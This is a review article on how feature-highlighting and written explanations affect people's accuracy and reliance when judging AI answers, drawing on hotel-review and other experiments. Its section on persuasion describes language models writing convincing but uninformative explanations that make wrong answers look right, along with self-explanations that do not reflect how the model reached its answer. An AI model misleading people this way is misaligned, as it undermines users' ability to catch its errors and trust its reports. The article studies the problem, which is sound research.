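# How explanation format affects human accuracy in judging AI outputs

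## The two formats and how human judgement is scored

People often make judgements with an AI system's help, as when a moderator decides whether a review is genuine or a doctor reads an X-ray. Many such systems give an explanation along with the answer. Explainable AI is the research field that builds and tests these explanations, partly in the hope that a good one lets the person notice when the answer is wrong. Some explanations mark the words or pixels that mattered, while others describe, usually in sentences, what is present in the case and why it supports the answer.

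*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) uses a hotel review that shows the difference. The reviewer thanks the hotel for a wonderful stay in Chicago, calls the room gorgeous and very tidy, and promises to come back. A classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, correctly labelled the review deceptive, as the writer had never stayed at the hotel.

One way to explain the verdict is to colour words. Lai and colleagues coloured the ten words that weighed most, with "chicago", "my", "will" and four others in red for deceptive, and "on", "that" and "very" in green for genuine. A reader learns that "Chicago" counted against the review and will probably wonder why, since an honest guest at a Chicago hotel might well name the city. Another way is to explain in a sentence that invented reviews tend to give little concrete detail about rooms and layout, and that this one praises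 the room without describing its size or where anything is. The sentence follows a guideline that Lai and colleagues took from earlier research on deceptive reviews. The two explanations are related, because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places, but a reader who sees only the coloured word has to work that out unaided.

A *feature-highlighting explanation* marks the parts of the input or output that supposedly mattered, without saying why they matter. A *saliency map* is one that takes the form of a heat map over an image or text. A *phenomenon-describing explanation* states what pattern or cause is present in the case and why it supports the answer. The *AI advice* is the verdict itself, and an experimenter can show an explanation without it. Lai and Tan did this in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2019),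 where they highlighted ten words in a single colour so that the highlights would not reveal the verdict.

### Three distinctions that comparisons tend to mix

Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, separates marking from describing with an example in which someone must decide whether a text supports the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. One explanation picks out two sentences, one naming the album and the next giving its release date as July 1, 1997. Another supplies the link between them, which is that "It" in the second sentence refers to the album and the date attaches to "released". Tan calls the sentences evidence and the link a proximal mechanism, and argues that evidence alone does not explain because it carries no information about how it leads to the answer. That seems right about content, but it settles less about usefulness, since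 almost anyone who reads the two sentences will make the link without help, while few people will make it for "Chicago".

Writing a sentence does not guarantee a description either. Tan quotes an annotator who had to explain why "several bikers on a stone road, with spectators watching" implies that the bikers are on a stone road. The annotator wrote that the spectators imply a bike competition, which is phrased as a reason but does not explain why the implication holds.

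The contrast between pictures and words is independent of the one between marking and describing. Lai and colleagues also gave their participants a written explanation of the hotel verdict, which said that the AI predicted "deceptive" because the red words, which it then listed, go with deceptive reviews. Although this explanation is a full sentence with a "because", it still only marks words in the review. Similarly, "the lower left of the image mattered most" is a saliency map put into words. An experiment that compares a heat map with a sentence like this changes the medium but not the content.

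The distinction between explaining the model and explaining the case probably causes the most trouble. The coloured "Chicago" is a claim about the classifier, and it is correct if the classifier really relied on that word. The sentence about missing detail is a claim about the review and about invented reviews in general, so a person can check part of it by rereading the review, without knowing anything about the classifier. Lai and colleagues' simpler classifier weighs single words and does not represent a room's layout, so the sentence describes its computation at best loosely, as a summary of the weights on words like "bathroom" and "location". The sentence may still be a perfectly good reason to doubt the review.

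*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) partly formalises this separation. It proposes that people evaluate a language model's explanation of its own answer as an argument, rather than read it as a report on how the model reached that answer. It also maintains that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is in tension with the proposal. A reader who can test the argument against the case may not need to know how the model reached its answer, but an engineer checking whether a diagnostic model has been relying on patient ID numbers does.

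Studies of the two formats often vary several of these things at once. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, compared highlighted words with sentences from a language model, again on fake reviews. The highlights came from the classifier's internals, while the sentences came from prompts based on interviews with ten people about how they judge reviews. The sentences therefore differ from the highlights in two ways: they describe rather than mark, and they lean towards explaining the review rather than the model. If people do better or worse with the sentences, either difference could be the reason. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not like for like.

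Many real explanations mix formats. *Teach Me to Explain (2021)*, a review of datasets of human-written explanations, sorts them into highlights, free text and structured explanations, which use natural language within a set form. At least one dataset it lists under highlights also contains free text. In Lai and colleagues' study, the guideline about concrete detail came with sample words such as "small" and "bathroom". Explanations commonly pair a described pattern with a quotation from the case, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two parts in a study.

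### Where the explanations come from

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the usual definitions of two standards that apply to any explanation of a model. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning that produced the output. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other.

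Most highlights come from attribution methods, which score how much each part of the input contributed to one prediction. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), makes many copies of the input with random words removed or, for images, random patches greyed out. It records the model's output on each copy and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and the doctor sees that "sneeze" and "headache" counted for the prediction and "no fatigue" counted against it.

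SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. Suppose the features of the input arrive one at a time. Feature *i* gets the average, over all possible orders of arrival, of

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S),

where S is the set of features already present and v(S) is the model's output when only those are present. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts at the other end. It takes the output score of a neural network and passes it backwards, splitting it at each layer among the units that contributed, so that the total stays the same all the way down to the words or pixels. Grad-CAM is for image networks. It takes the pattern maps in a late layer that still keeps track of location, weights each one by how strongly the score for the predicted class responds to it, adds them up, keeps the positive part and stretches the result over the image.

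Each of these methods involves a choice that the finished heat map does not show. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with a model that multiplies two numbers, f = x₁·x₂, at the point (1, 1). How the credit is divided depends on the baseline, the point used for comparison. With a baseline of (0, 0) each feature gets half the credit, while with (1, 0) the second feature gets all of it. Both answers are correct for their baselines, but a reader who sees only the colours cannot tell which baseline was used. The methods also disagree considerably in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also report that guided backpropagation produces similar-looking maps even after the network's weights are replaced with random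 numbers, so its maps can hardly reveal much about the network.

Mathematical results support the same conclusion. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for moderately rich models, a class of methods that includes SHAP can fail to beat random guessing on questions people routinely use them to answer, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. A score of zero does not show that the model ignores the feature, but Bilodeau and colleagues found a clinical-trial analysis in which researchers interpreted near-zero scores that way. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, gave a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking of them by overall importance can be faithful, stable under retraining and complete all at once. They give the example of a lending model in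 which income and debt-to-income ratio can swap first place in the ranking from one training run to the next.

Ribeiro and colleagues conceded from the start that complete faithfulness is often impossible without describing the whole model. In one of their examples, a model calls photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned. No selection of patches can express that reason, because the tone covers the whole image, but a four-word sentence could.

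A written description may not be true of the model. Language models now write most descriptions, and Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model writes its explanation by the same process that produced its answer, with no access to information about that process. A language model can also put another method's scores into prose, but it may over-interpret them, leave some out or invent causal claims.

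*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations by inserting a word into a question and checking whether the answer changes. For example, a model might be asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If adding "secretly" changes the answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out. The score is the correlation, over many such questions, between the word changing the answer and the explanation mentioning it. Two models with 8 billion parameters scored near zero at first, and training on this objective raised the score to as much as 0.66. Both models are small by current standards, so larger ones may not start near zero. The test also covers only the influence of the inserted words.

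Whether an explanation accurately describes the model does not determine whether it helps the person reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights don't show how the model reached its answer, but users would still judge its answers more accurately with them, because the sensible-looking highlights accompany the right answers. Human accuracy must therefore be measured separately.

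### Measuring reliance and accuracy

*Overreliance* is accepting AI advice that is wrong. *Under-reliance* is rejecting advice that is right, or failing to correct one's own error after seeing useful help. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that a person's stated trust in a system is a poor guide to these behaviours.

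In 20 of those 22 experiments, people answered once alone and again after seeing the advice. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible combinations. Researchers label these in two ways. One method considers only the advice and the final answer, while the other considers only cases where either the person's first answer or the advice was right, but not both.

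| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Label from advice and final answer | Label from change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | none |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | none |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | correct AI reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | incorrect AI reliance |
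| right | wrong | right | appropriate | correct self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | none |
| right | right | right | appropriate | none |

The choice of scheme matters in the top row, where the person was wrong before the AI gave any advice and stayed wrong, but the more common scheme still records overreliance. *Knowing About Knowing (2023)* gives formulas for the two rates that the stricter scheme produces. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people end up right when their first answer was wrong and the advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they end up right when their first answer was right and the advice was wrong. Neither rate can be calculated when people see the advice from the outset, because there is no first answer.

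Some common measures don't account for correctness. The *agreement fraction* is the share of a person's final answers that match the AI's, and the *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. *Weight of advice* measures how far someone moves towards the AI's answer on a continuous scale. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI (2025)* treats these as descriptions of how much people rely on a system. They don't show whether people should have relied on it, since someone who accepts every answer has perfect agreement even with a bad system.

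Plain accuracy, which 16 of Raees and Papangelis's 22 studies report, has a subtler defect, and it is easiest to see in a formula. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy. Let *a* be the share of cases with right advice in which the person's final answer is right. Let *r* be *error recovery*, the share of cases with wrong advice in which the person still reaches the right answer. Then

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r.

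When there are two possible answers, r is one minus the rate of overreliance. With more than two, r can be lower than that, because a person may reject the AI's wrong answer and pick another wrong one.

In an invented example, an AI is right 80% of the time. Without an explanation, people have a = 0.80 and r = 0.60. With one, they find the AI more convincing whether it is right or wrong, so a rises to 0.88 and r falls to 0.45. Over 1,000 cases, people get 704 right instead of 640 when the AI is right, but recover from only 90 of its errors instead of 120. Their overall accuracy rises from 76% to 79.4%. Reporting accuracy alone would make the explanation look like a success and hide the fact that people now catch a quarter fewer of the AI's mistakes.

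If the AI is right only half the time, the same explanation, with the same values of a and r, lowers accuracy from 70% to 66.5%. The explanation raises accuracy by 0.08 when the AI is right and lowers it by 0.15 when the AI is wrong, so the two effects cancel when 0.08p = 0.15(1 − p), or p ≈ 0.65. The explanation seems to help above that value and hurt below it, though its effect on people's judgement is the same throughout. An experimenter who picks test cases so that the AI is wrong half the time has therefore, perhaps unintentionally, chosen a value of p at which this explanation seems to hurt.

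The formula also gives the condition for *complementary performance*, where person and AI together score higher than either does alone. To beat the AI, people must correct more of its errors than they introduce by rejecting its right answers, so (1 − p)·r must exceed p·(1 − a). In the example with p = 0.8, people who see the explanation correct 90 errors and introduce 96. They score 79.4%, slightly below the 80% they would have scored by accepting every answer.

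Using a and r measured at one value of p to calculate accuracy at another assumes that people behave the same way whatever the AI's error rate. They may not, because someone who keeps seeing mistakes could well become warier, which would raise r and lower a. The recalculated accuracy is therefore an estimate, but it is still a better guide than a single accuracy figure from a test whose mix of right and wrong advice differs from the mix in use. Readers can calculate it only if the study reports a and r separately.

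## Theories of why an explanation helps or misleads

Five ideas cover most of researchers' theories about why an explanation makes people better or worse at judging an AI's answer. More than one may apply to the same reader, but each suggests a different remedy when people keep accepting wrong answers.

### Whether checking is worth the effort

Earlier accounts mostly attributed overreliance to bias, such as a tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, or to the trust that any explanation creates by its presence. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, object that people often do overrule automation. For example, people rarely send their boss a suggested auto-reply when the email matters, and they correct a virtual assistant that has misunderstood them. The researchers propose that people choose, perhaps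 without noticing, between accepting the AI's answer, checking it and doing the task alone, based on which gives the best return on effort.

Vasconcelos and colleagues make the argument in words, but it is easier to follow with a formula. Suppose a right answer is worth B to someone who believes the AI is right with probability q. Accepting is then worth qB. Checking costs effort c and leaves the person right with probability s, so it is worth sB − c. Checking beats accepting when

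(s − q)·B > c.

If B is $1, q is 0.80 and s is 0.98, checking is worthwhile as long as the person values the effort at less than 18 cents. An explanation can make checking worthwhile by lowering c or raising s. It makes no difference if using it takes as much work as doing the task, and Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect this was the case in many earlier experiments. For example, someone guessing the calories in a photographed meal gains little from a list of ingredients, because they then have to guess the calories in each ingredient.

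Explanations should therefore reduce overreliance most on hard tasks, where working alone takes a lot of effort but checking may still take little. Explanations that are easier to follow should reduce it more, and so should higher pay for right answers. None of these predictions depends on whether an explanation uses marking or description. In the maze experiments that tested the idea, the explanation that took less effort to check was a highlighted path, and the one that took more was a list of written directions.

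The formula also shows how an explanation could backfire. If an explanation raises q from 0.80 to 0.95, checking is worthwhile only when it costs less than 3 cents, so an explanation that makes checking easier can also make it seem pointless. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) treats q as something people learn. In its model, users find out how reliable the AI is only when they check, and unchecked answers leave them with too favorable an impression. People who stop checking may therefore never learn that they should start again.

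The account would fail if people accepted as many wrong answers as before when checking took much less effort and the task, pay and advice stayed the same. The main difficulty is that effort is subjective, so a defender can explain away almost any null result by saying the task was too easy or the explanation too hard. Vasconcelos and colleagues come close to this when they suggest that an earlier study's sentiment task was too easy for people to need help and its law-exam explanations were too complicated to help them. Their best reply is that researchers can measure an explanation's value separately, by testing how much pay people will give up for it.

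### Whether the reader can check the answer at all

Effort helps only if the explanation contains something to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Someone who cannot verify the answer has to accept it blindly or ignore it, and neither policy lets the person and AI together outperform the better of the two alone. Verification lets the person keep the AI's correct answers and work only on the rest.

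In their example, an AI picks one of 1,000 labels for a picture and is right 10% of the time, while a person, Avery, is right 80% of the time alone. If the explanations let Avery recognise every right answer, Avery accepts those and solves the others unaided, scoring 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Even a very inaccurate AI then improves Avery's score, provided Avery does as well as usual on the pictures the AI gets wrong.

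Fok and Weld compare a useful explanation to the certificates that computer scientists use for problems that are slow to solve but quick to check. For example, finding out whether three colours are enough to colour a network so that no two linked points match can take an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once. Similarly, a path through a maze is easier to check than to find.

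Fok and Weld expect an explanation to help only if it lets the reader check the AI's answer. Suppose an AI has to pick the nearest of a maze's three exits. They expect a drawing of the path to its chosen exit not to help, because it doesn't show that the other exits are further away. They do expect a drawing of the shortest path to each of the three exits to help. The reader also needs to know what a right answer looks like. For a prostate scan, that means knowing where the prostate is and what a dark patch suggests. For some questions, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, no explanation can settle the answer because the outcome depends on things nobody can see yet.

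On this account, the same format can succeed on one task and fail on another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm where Einstein was born. Highlighted praise for a film's special effects is not enough to confirm that a review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Explanations that describe the case in a sentence also vary in how easily they can be checked. A reader can check "the review never mentions the room's size" but mostly cannot check "the tone seems insincere".

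Explanations that nobody could check would count against the verifiability argument if they still helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The imaginary system in the previous section, which marks punctuation whenever it is wrong, would produce such explanations. Fok and Weld acknowledge a similar case, in which a doctor should worry if an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, though the patient may still have cancer. They think such clear signs of error are rare because an AI often errs for a believable reason.

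A more serious worry is that "verifiable" could come to mean little more than "helpful". Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from studies whose results were already published, and the five they classed as verifiable were the only clear cases of complementary performance. But researchers can specify verifiability before they run a study, as the prediction about the three exits shows.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measure what they call error verifiability by a rater's average accuracy when shown the explanation. The average gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to cases the rater had judged correctly and incorrectly without the explanation. A rater who accepts every answer scores 50%. Because the score measures only how well raters judge with the explanation, a high score cannot prove that the explanation helped them by letting them check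 the answer.

### The reason the reader has to supply

*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) starts from how people explain one another's actions. In its example, a self-driving car crashes because debris on its camera made the software read a 20 km/h sign as 50. This explanation makes sense because it includes something in the world (the sign and the debris), how the software interpreted it, and an implied contrast with what would have happened if the camera had been clean. When an explanation leaves out one of these parts, people fill it in by imagining what they would have thought.

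A highlight shows which part of the input affected the output, but not how the model used it. A heat map over the speed sign would accurately show that the sign mattered, but most readers would also assume that the software had read it correctly. Jacovi and colleagues also discuss a classifier that labels "Best Mexican I've ever had!" a positive review and highlights "Mexican". One reader might think the classifier responds to the country, and another to the type of food. The two readers would then make different predictions about the classifier's output if the reviewer had written "Indian" or "fish" instead.

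Readers also have to guess why a person or model highlighted particular words. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, distinguish a highlight that summarises what matters in a text from one that gives evidence for a decision already made. Their example is a long, mixed review of a book holder with only the word "nice" highlighted. The word is fair evidence for a positive verdict, but a reader who takes it for a summary will miss the complaints about the price and the clamps.

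Sentences tend to name a feature without showing where the model found it. A model's explanation might be that a cat is a carnivore "because it has whiskers" when the model actually mistook blades of grass for whiskers. A reader who sees the cat's real whiskers would then agree. The account therefore favours descriptions over highlights when a highlight's meaning is unclear, but it predicts that a description tied to a location will do better than either alone. Jacovi and colleagues also recommend letting people change the input and see how the output changes, so that they can find out when they have guessed wrong.

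This theory is about how people understand an AI, and Jacovi and colleagues deliberately set aside whether the AI's answer is right. One objection is that a person can misunderstand the model and still judge its answer well. Readers can also supply an obvious reason correctly, as with the two sentences about the album's release date. The best reply is probably that the mistake is sometimes in the missing reason. For example, a passenger who can see a 20 sign and learns that the car read 50 needs no further help to spot the error. The theory would be of little use in explaining accuracy if people given both a highlight and the correct reason did no better than people given only the highlight, even on cases where several reasons fit.

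### When a good argument supports a wrong answer

An explanation can mislead because a language model can write a sensible-sounding reason for almost any answer. Readers who cannot test the reason have to go by how convincing it sounds, and it may sound just as convincing when the answer is wrong. They then accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, call such explanations "persuasive but not informative". Herrewijnen and colleagues use an existing term, adversarial helpfulness, for explanations that make wrong answers look right.

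Training may make this worse. Developers tune many language models on which answers people prefer, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that this also makes the text around wrong answers read more smoothly, removing awkwardness that might have alerted a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg object to persuasiveness as a goal, arguing that someone consulting an AI wants to understand its decision, not to be persuaded that a wrong answer is right.

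The persuasion account predicts that written descriptions will raise acceptance more than highlights, which offer no argument, and that the gap will be widest where people cannot check the answer. It also predicts that acceptance will rise about as much for wrong advice as for right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) and *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) both report roughly this pattern for written explanations. People who trust any AI that explains itself would produce the same pattern, so it does not prove persuasion. Stronger evidence may be that people in the second study took longer to decide when the explanations were persuasive, which fits weighing an argument better than accepting an answer to save effort.

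*Show me the evidence* (2026) found a case in fact-checking that counts against the account, because fluent text did not increase acceptance of wrong advice. Its explanations picked out parts of the evidence and described how each contributed to the AI's verdict, and they did not increase overreliance compared with no explanation. A defender can reply that readers could compare these sentences with the evidence and notice where the two disagreed. This is reasonable, but it limits the claim to fluent sentences that readers cannot or do not test. The same study also warns that cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive.

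### Verdicts that explanations give away

Some experimenters hide the AI's verdict and show only the explanation, hoping that people will think for themselves. People may instead work out which answer the explanation favours and follow it. They would then do well when the AI is right and badly when it is wrong, without understanding the case any better.

Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which people must decide whether a person or an AI wrote a post about starting a new job. One hint directs them to informal, emotive words like "pumped" and "nervous", and another to neatly balanced contrasts like "pumped but pretty nervous too". The first hint suggests a human author and the second an AI, though neither names an answer.

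Highlights can be one-sided in the same way, and even when they are all one colour, the choice of words can reveal the verdict. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that an attribution method that looks only at the predicted class can omit features that count against that class, making it seem likelier than it is, even when the model is as good as possible. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the positions of the highlights could also reveal the verdict, for instance if they were at the start of the text for one class and at the end for another. They were able to predict several models' decisions better than chance from the positions alone, though human readers would rarely notice such a pattern. Sentences probably reveal more than highlights, because they have to state what a feature suggests.

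*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tests for leaks by giving an observer, usually another language model, the explanation without the case. If the observer can name the model's answer, the explanation leaks it. The paper then measures how much explanations improve the observer's predictions over seeing the case alone, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and averages the two results. In a hypothetical example, if 900 leaking explanations improved prediction by 30 percentage points and 100 non-leaking ones improved it by 2, the plain average would be about 27 points and the adjusted average 16.

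Hase and colleagues estimate that human-written explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. They do not regard leaking as a fault in itself, which seems right, since an explanation that supports an answer can hardly avoid pointing to it. The explanation's value depends on whether it contributes anything else.

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) provides the best evidence that an explanation can get people to reason about a question instead of only working out which answer the AI favors. Participants chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Those who saw only an explanation, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, did better on later questions they answered without help, while those who also saw a recommendation showed no measurable learning. If the first group had only worked out the AI's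 answer, they should not have learned anything either. The simulated AI was always right, so the study cannot show what people would have done with an explanation that pointed to the wrong meal.

### Where the accounts disagree

The last column of the table covers one change, a longer description with more detail the reader can check, because the accounts disagree about it most clearly.

| Account | Feature-highlighting explanation | Phenomenon-describing explanation | Longer description with more checkable detail |
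|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and benefit | helps if the marks make checking cheap | helps if using it takes less work than the task | helps unless the extra reading costs more than it saves |
| Verifiability | helps if the marked part settles the answer | helps if the reader can test the claim against the case | helps |
| Missing reason | misleads where several reasons fit the marks | supplies the meaning but may leave out its cause | helps if it says what in the case prompted the claim |
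| Persuasion | changes acceptance little | raises acceptance of right and wrong answers | raises acceptance of wrong answers further |
| Hidden verdict | leads people towards the answer the marks favour | leads them there more strongly | makes the verdict plainer but adds no understanding |

The two accounts also predict different effects of withholding the AI's verdict. On the cost-benefit account, people should catch more errors because they can no longer simply accept the verdict and have to work with the explanation. If the explanation gives the verdict away, accepting it is almost as easy as before, so error recovery should barely change. The two accounts can predict the same results when the AI is right, so a test needs cases where it is wrong.

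The effect of smoother prose is harder to predict. Text that is easier to understand should reduce overreliance if people overrely because explanations take effort to follow, but increase it if fluency persuades them. Zhu and colleagues found that rewording explanations without adding information did not help raters catch errors, but most of those raters were language models, which do not tire of reading as people do.

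Whether a longer explanation helps or misleads probably depends on how many people check it. For example, an AI might wrongly judge a hotel review to be fake and explain that it lacks detail about the room. A longer explanation might add that the review never mentions the room's size, floor or view. If the review does describe the view, the added detail makes the mistake easy to catch for anyone who rereads the review, but to those who don't, the list of specifics looks like careful work.

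The same explanation could help careful readers on a hard case and mislead hurried readers on an easy one. As a hypothetical example, suppose that people who check catch 50% of errors with a short explanation and 80% with a long one, while people who do not check catch 40% and 30%. If k is the share of people who check, the longer explanation changes the share of errors caught by 0.30k − 0.10(1 − k), which is positive only when k is above 25%. The added length may also lower k by making the explanation more tiring to use.

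An experimenter could separate the two effects by adding another text of the same length with extra details that readers cannot check, such as how often fake reviews elsewhere use certain phrases. If length and specificity persuade people, both long texts should lower error recovery among readers who do not check the details. Among readers who do check, only the text with checkable details should raise error recovery if verifiability helps.

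## Experiments on highlighted words and written guidance in classification tasks

In much of the early research on explanations, people sorted texts or records into categories with a classifier's help. Most of the classifiers were simple ones that added up weights for words or took a vote among decision trees, so their accuracy is now mainly of historical interest. The evidence on how people use highlighted words, written rules or similar cases to decide whether to believe a classifier's answer is probably more relevant today.

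### Highlighted words in hotel reviews

Lai and Tan used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels. Half were genuine TripAdvisor reviews, and paid crowd workers wrote fake ones for the other half. The AI was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which learns one weight for each word and adds up the weights of the words in a review. It was right on 87% of the test reviews. Each condition had 80 online participants, who each judged 20 reviews after three practice reviews and earned a small bonus for every right answer.

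Some participants saw the review without a verdict, either alone or with one of three explanations: ten words highlighted in one colour, a heat map that shaded those ten words by weight, or two similar reviews from the training data, one genuine and one deceptive. Other participants saw the verdict, either alone or with additional information.

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
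| Explanation without the verdict | slightly higher |
| Verdict | 61.9% |
| Verdict and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Verdict and heat map | 72.5% |
| Verdict and a statement that the AI is 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| The SVM alone | 87% |

Without the verdict, the gains from the highlights and the heat map were small but statistically significant, while the gain from similar reviews was not significant. Lai and Tan suspect that the highlights might not have helped at all without the practice reviews. One participant had noticed that a deceptive practice review was full of "my" and "I", and went on to look for those words.

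The heat map helped much more when it came with the verdict, but largely because people then followed the verdict more often. To test whether any highlighting would have this effect, Lai and Tan showed another group the verdict with a heat map over randomly chosen words. That group followed 73.4% of verdicts, significantly more than people who saw the verdict alone. People with the real heat map followed 78.7%, so the real weights made some difference, but part of the effect came from meaningless highlighting. People also followed the verdict more when told that the AI was 50% accurate than when given no accuracy figure, although 50% is no better than chance on a two-way choice. This effect disappeared when the statement added that 50% meant 5 right answers out of 10.

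The published figures also allow a rough check on whether people with the real heat map could tell right verdicts from wrong ones. As before, *p* is the AI's accuracy, and *a* and *r* are people's accuracy when it is right and when it is wrong, so

share of verdicts followed = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − r) = 0.787

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r = 0.725.

Every test review appeared equally often in each condition, so p is 0.87. Solving the two equations gives a ≈ 0.79 and r ≈ 0.26, which means people followed about 79% of right verdicts and 74% of wrong ones. This difference is small and was not statistically significant in Lai and Tan's own test. The heat map raised accuracy mainly by leading people to defer to a classifier that was far better at the task than they were, and accepting every verdict would have raised their accuracy further.

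### Tutorials and written guidelines

Lai and Tan thought that highlights might work better with a written explanation of why the words mattered. In a follow-up study, Lai and colleagues tested written guidance in three experiments on the same reviews. Each experiment had 480 participants and hypotheses registered in advance. The main classifier was again a linear SVM, which classified 86.3% of test reviews correctly.

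In the first experiment, participants went through a tutorial and then judged 20 reviews with no further help. One tutorial was a list of six guidelines, which stayed on screen for at least 30 seconds. According to the guidelines, deceptive reviews tend to focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip, and to use more superlatives. Three other tutorials each showed ten example reviews with the SVM's verdict and coloured words, and a fifth combined guidelines with examples. Accuracy after a tutorial was about 60%. Only the guidelines tutorial and the tutorial with randomly selected examples did significantly better than no training, and no tutorial did significantly better than another. Participants liked the combined tutorial best, and 90% called it useful, but it did not produce the highest accuracy.

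The written guidelines therefore taught people about as much as the highlighted examples did. This is limited evidence about phenomenon-describing explanations, because the guidelines describe deceptive reviews in general. A reader has to remember six rules, decide which ones apply to the review, and weigh them against each other. A sentence saying that this review praises the room without describing it would spare the reader those steps.

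Among 16 students interviewed, all eight who had seen the guidelines remembered a couple of the rules and used them. All 12 who had studied examples were confused about why the coloured words counted for or against a review, and they made up reasons to help themselves remember, as the missing-reason account would predict. Several asked for an explanation of each word. In the large experiment, however, guidelines had no advantage over examples, so knowing a reason for a pattern may not be enough to apply it well after a minute's study.

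The second experiment gave everyone the combined tutorial and varied the help they had while judging. Highlights in one colour did not significantly change accuracy. Red and green highlights, as in the "Chicago" example, raised it to about 70%. Adding the verdict, the guidelines and a statement of the SVM's accuracy did not significantly improve it further.

The coloured highlights probably revealed the SVM's verdict. The SVM adds up word weights to reach its verdict, so it usually labelled reviews with a lot of dark red as deceptive. That would explain why two colours helped when one did not, and why adding the verdict then helped so little. It also makes it hard to conclude that the highlights improved anyone's understanding of deception.

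Participants scored about 70%, still some 16 points below the SVM. If people with no training or help would have scored about 51%, as in the earlier study, the tutorial and coloured highlights together closed slightly more than half of the gap. Of the 320 participants who had the coloured highlights, 26 beat the SVM on their own set of 20 reviews, compared with only 2 of 480 in the first experiment.

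The third experiment compared the SVM with BERT, an early neural language model that was right on 90.9% of the reviews. Although BERT was more accurate, people did worse with its highlights than with the SVM's, with or without training. One set of BERT highlights came from the model's internal attention scores, which have no sign, so they could only be in one colour. The other set came from LIME and used two colours, but still helped less than the SVM's. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that deep models are less consistent in which words they treat as important, and inconsistent patterns are presumably harder to learn from ten examples.

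### Similar cases and the use of intuition

People in the hotel studies had almost no ability to do the task themselves. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) used tasks that people already know something about. Thirteen participants used a short census profile to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and another 13 used an online biography to guess which of five professions a person had. The AI in both tasks was a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote.

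Each participant judged 16 cases alone and later judged the same 16 with the AI's advice, while thinking aloud. For eight cases, the advice came with a feature-highlighting explanation from LIME, shown as coloured words for biographies and as a bar chart of weights for census profiles. For the other eight, it came with an *example-based explanation*, which showed the two most similar cases from the training data, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer. The AI was right on 62.5% of the cases because Chen and colleagues deliberately included extra errors.

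| | Alone | With feature highlighting | With similar cases | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% | 62.5% |
| Biographies | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% | 62.5% |

With similar cases, people achieved complementary performance on both tasks. The published counts, added across the two tasks, show that the advantage over feature highlighting came entirely from when the AI was wrong. People then gave the right answer 34 of 78 times with similar cases and 16 of 78 times with feature highlighting. When the AI was right, they gave the right answer 114 of 130 times with either format.

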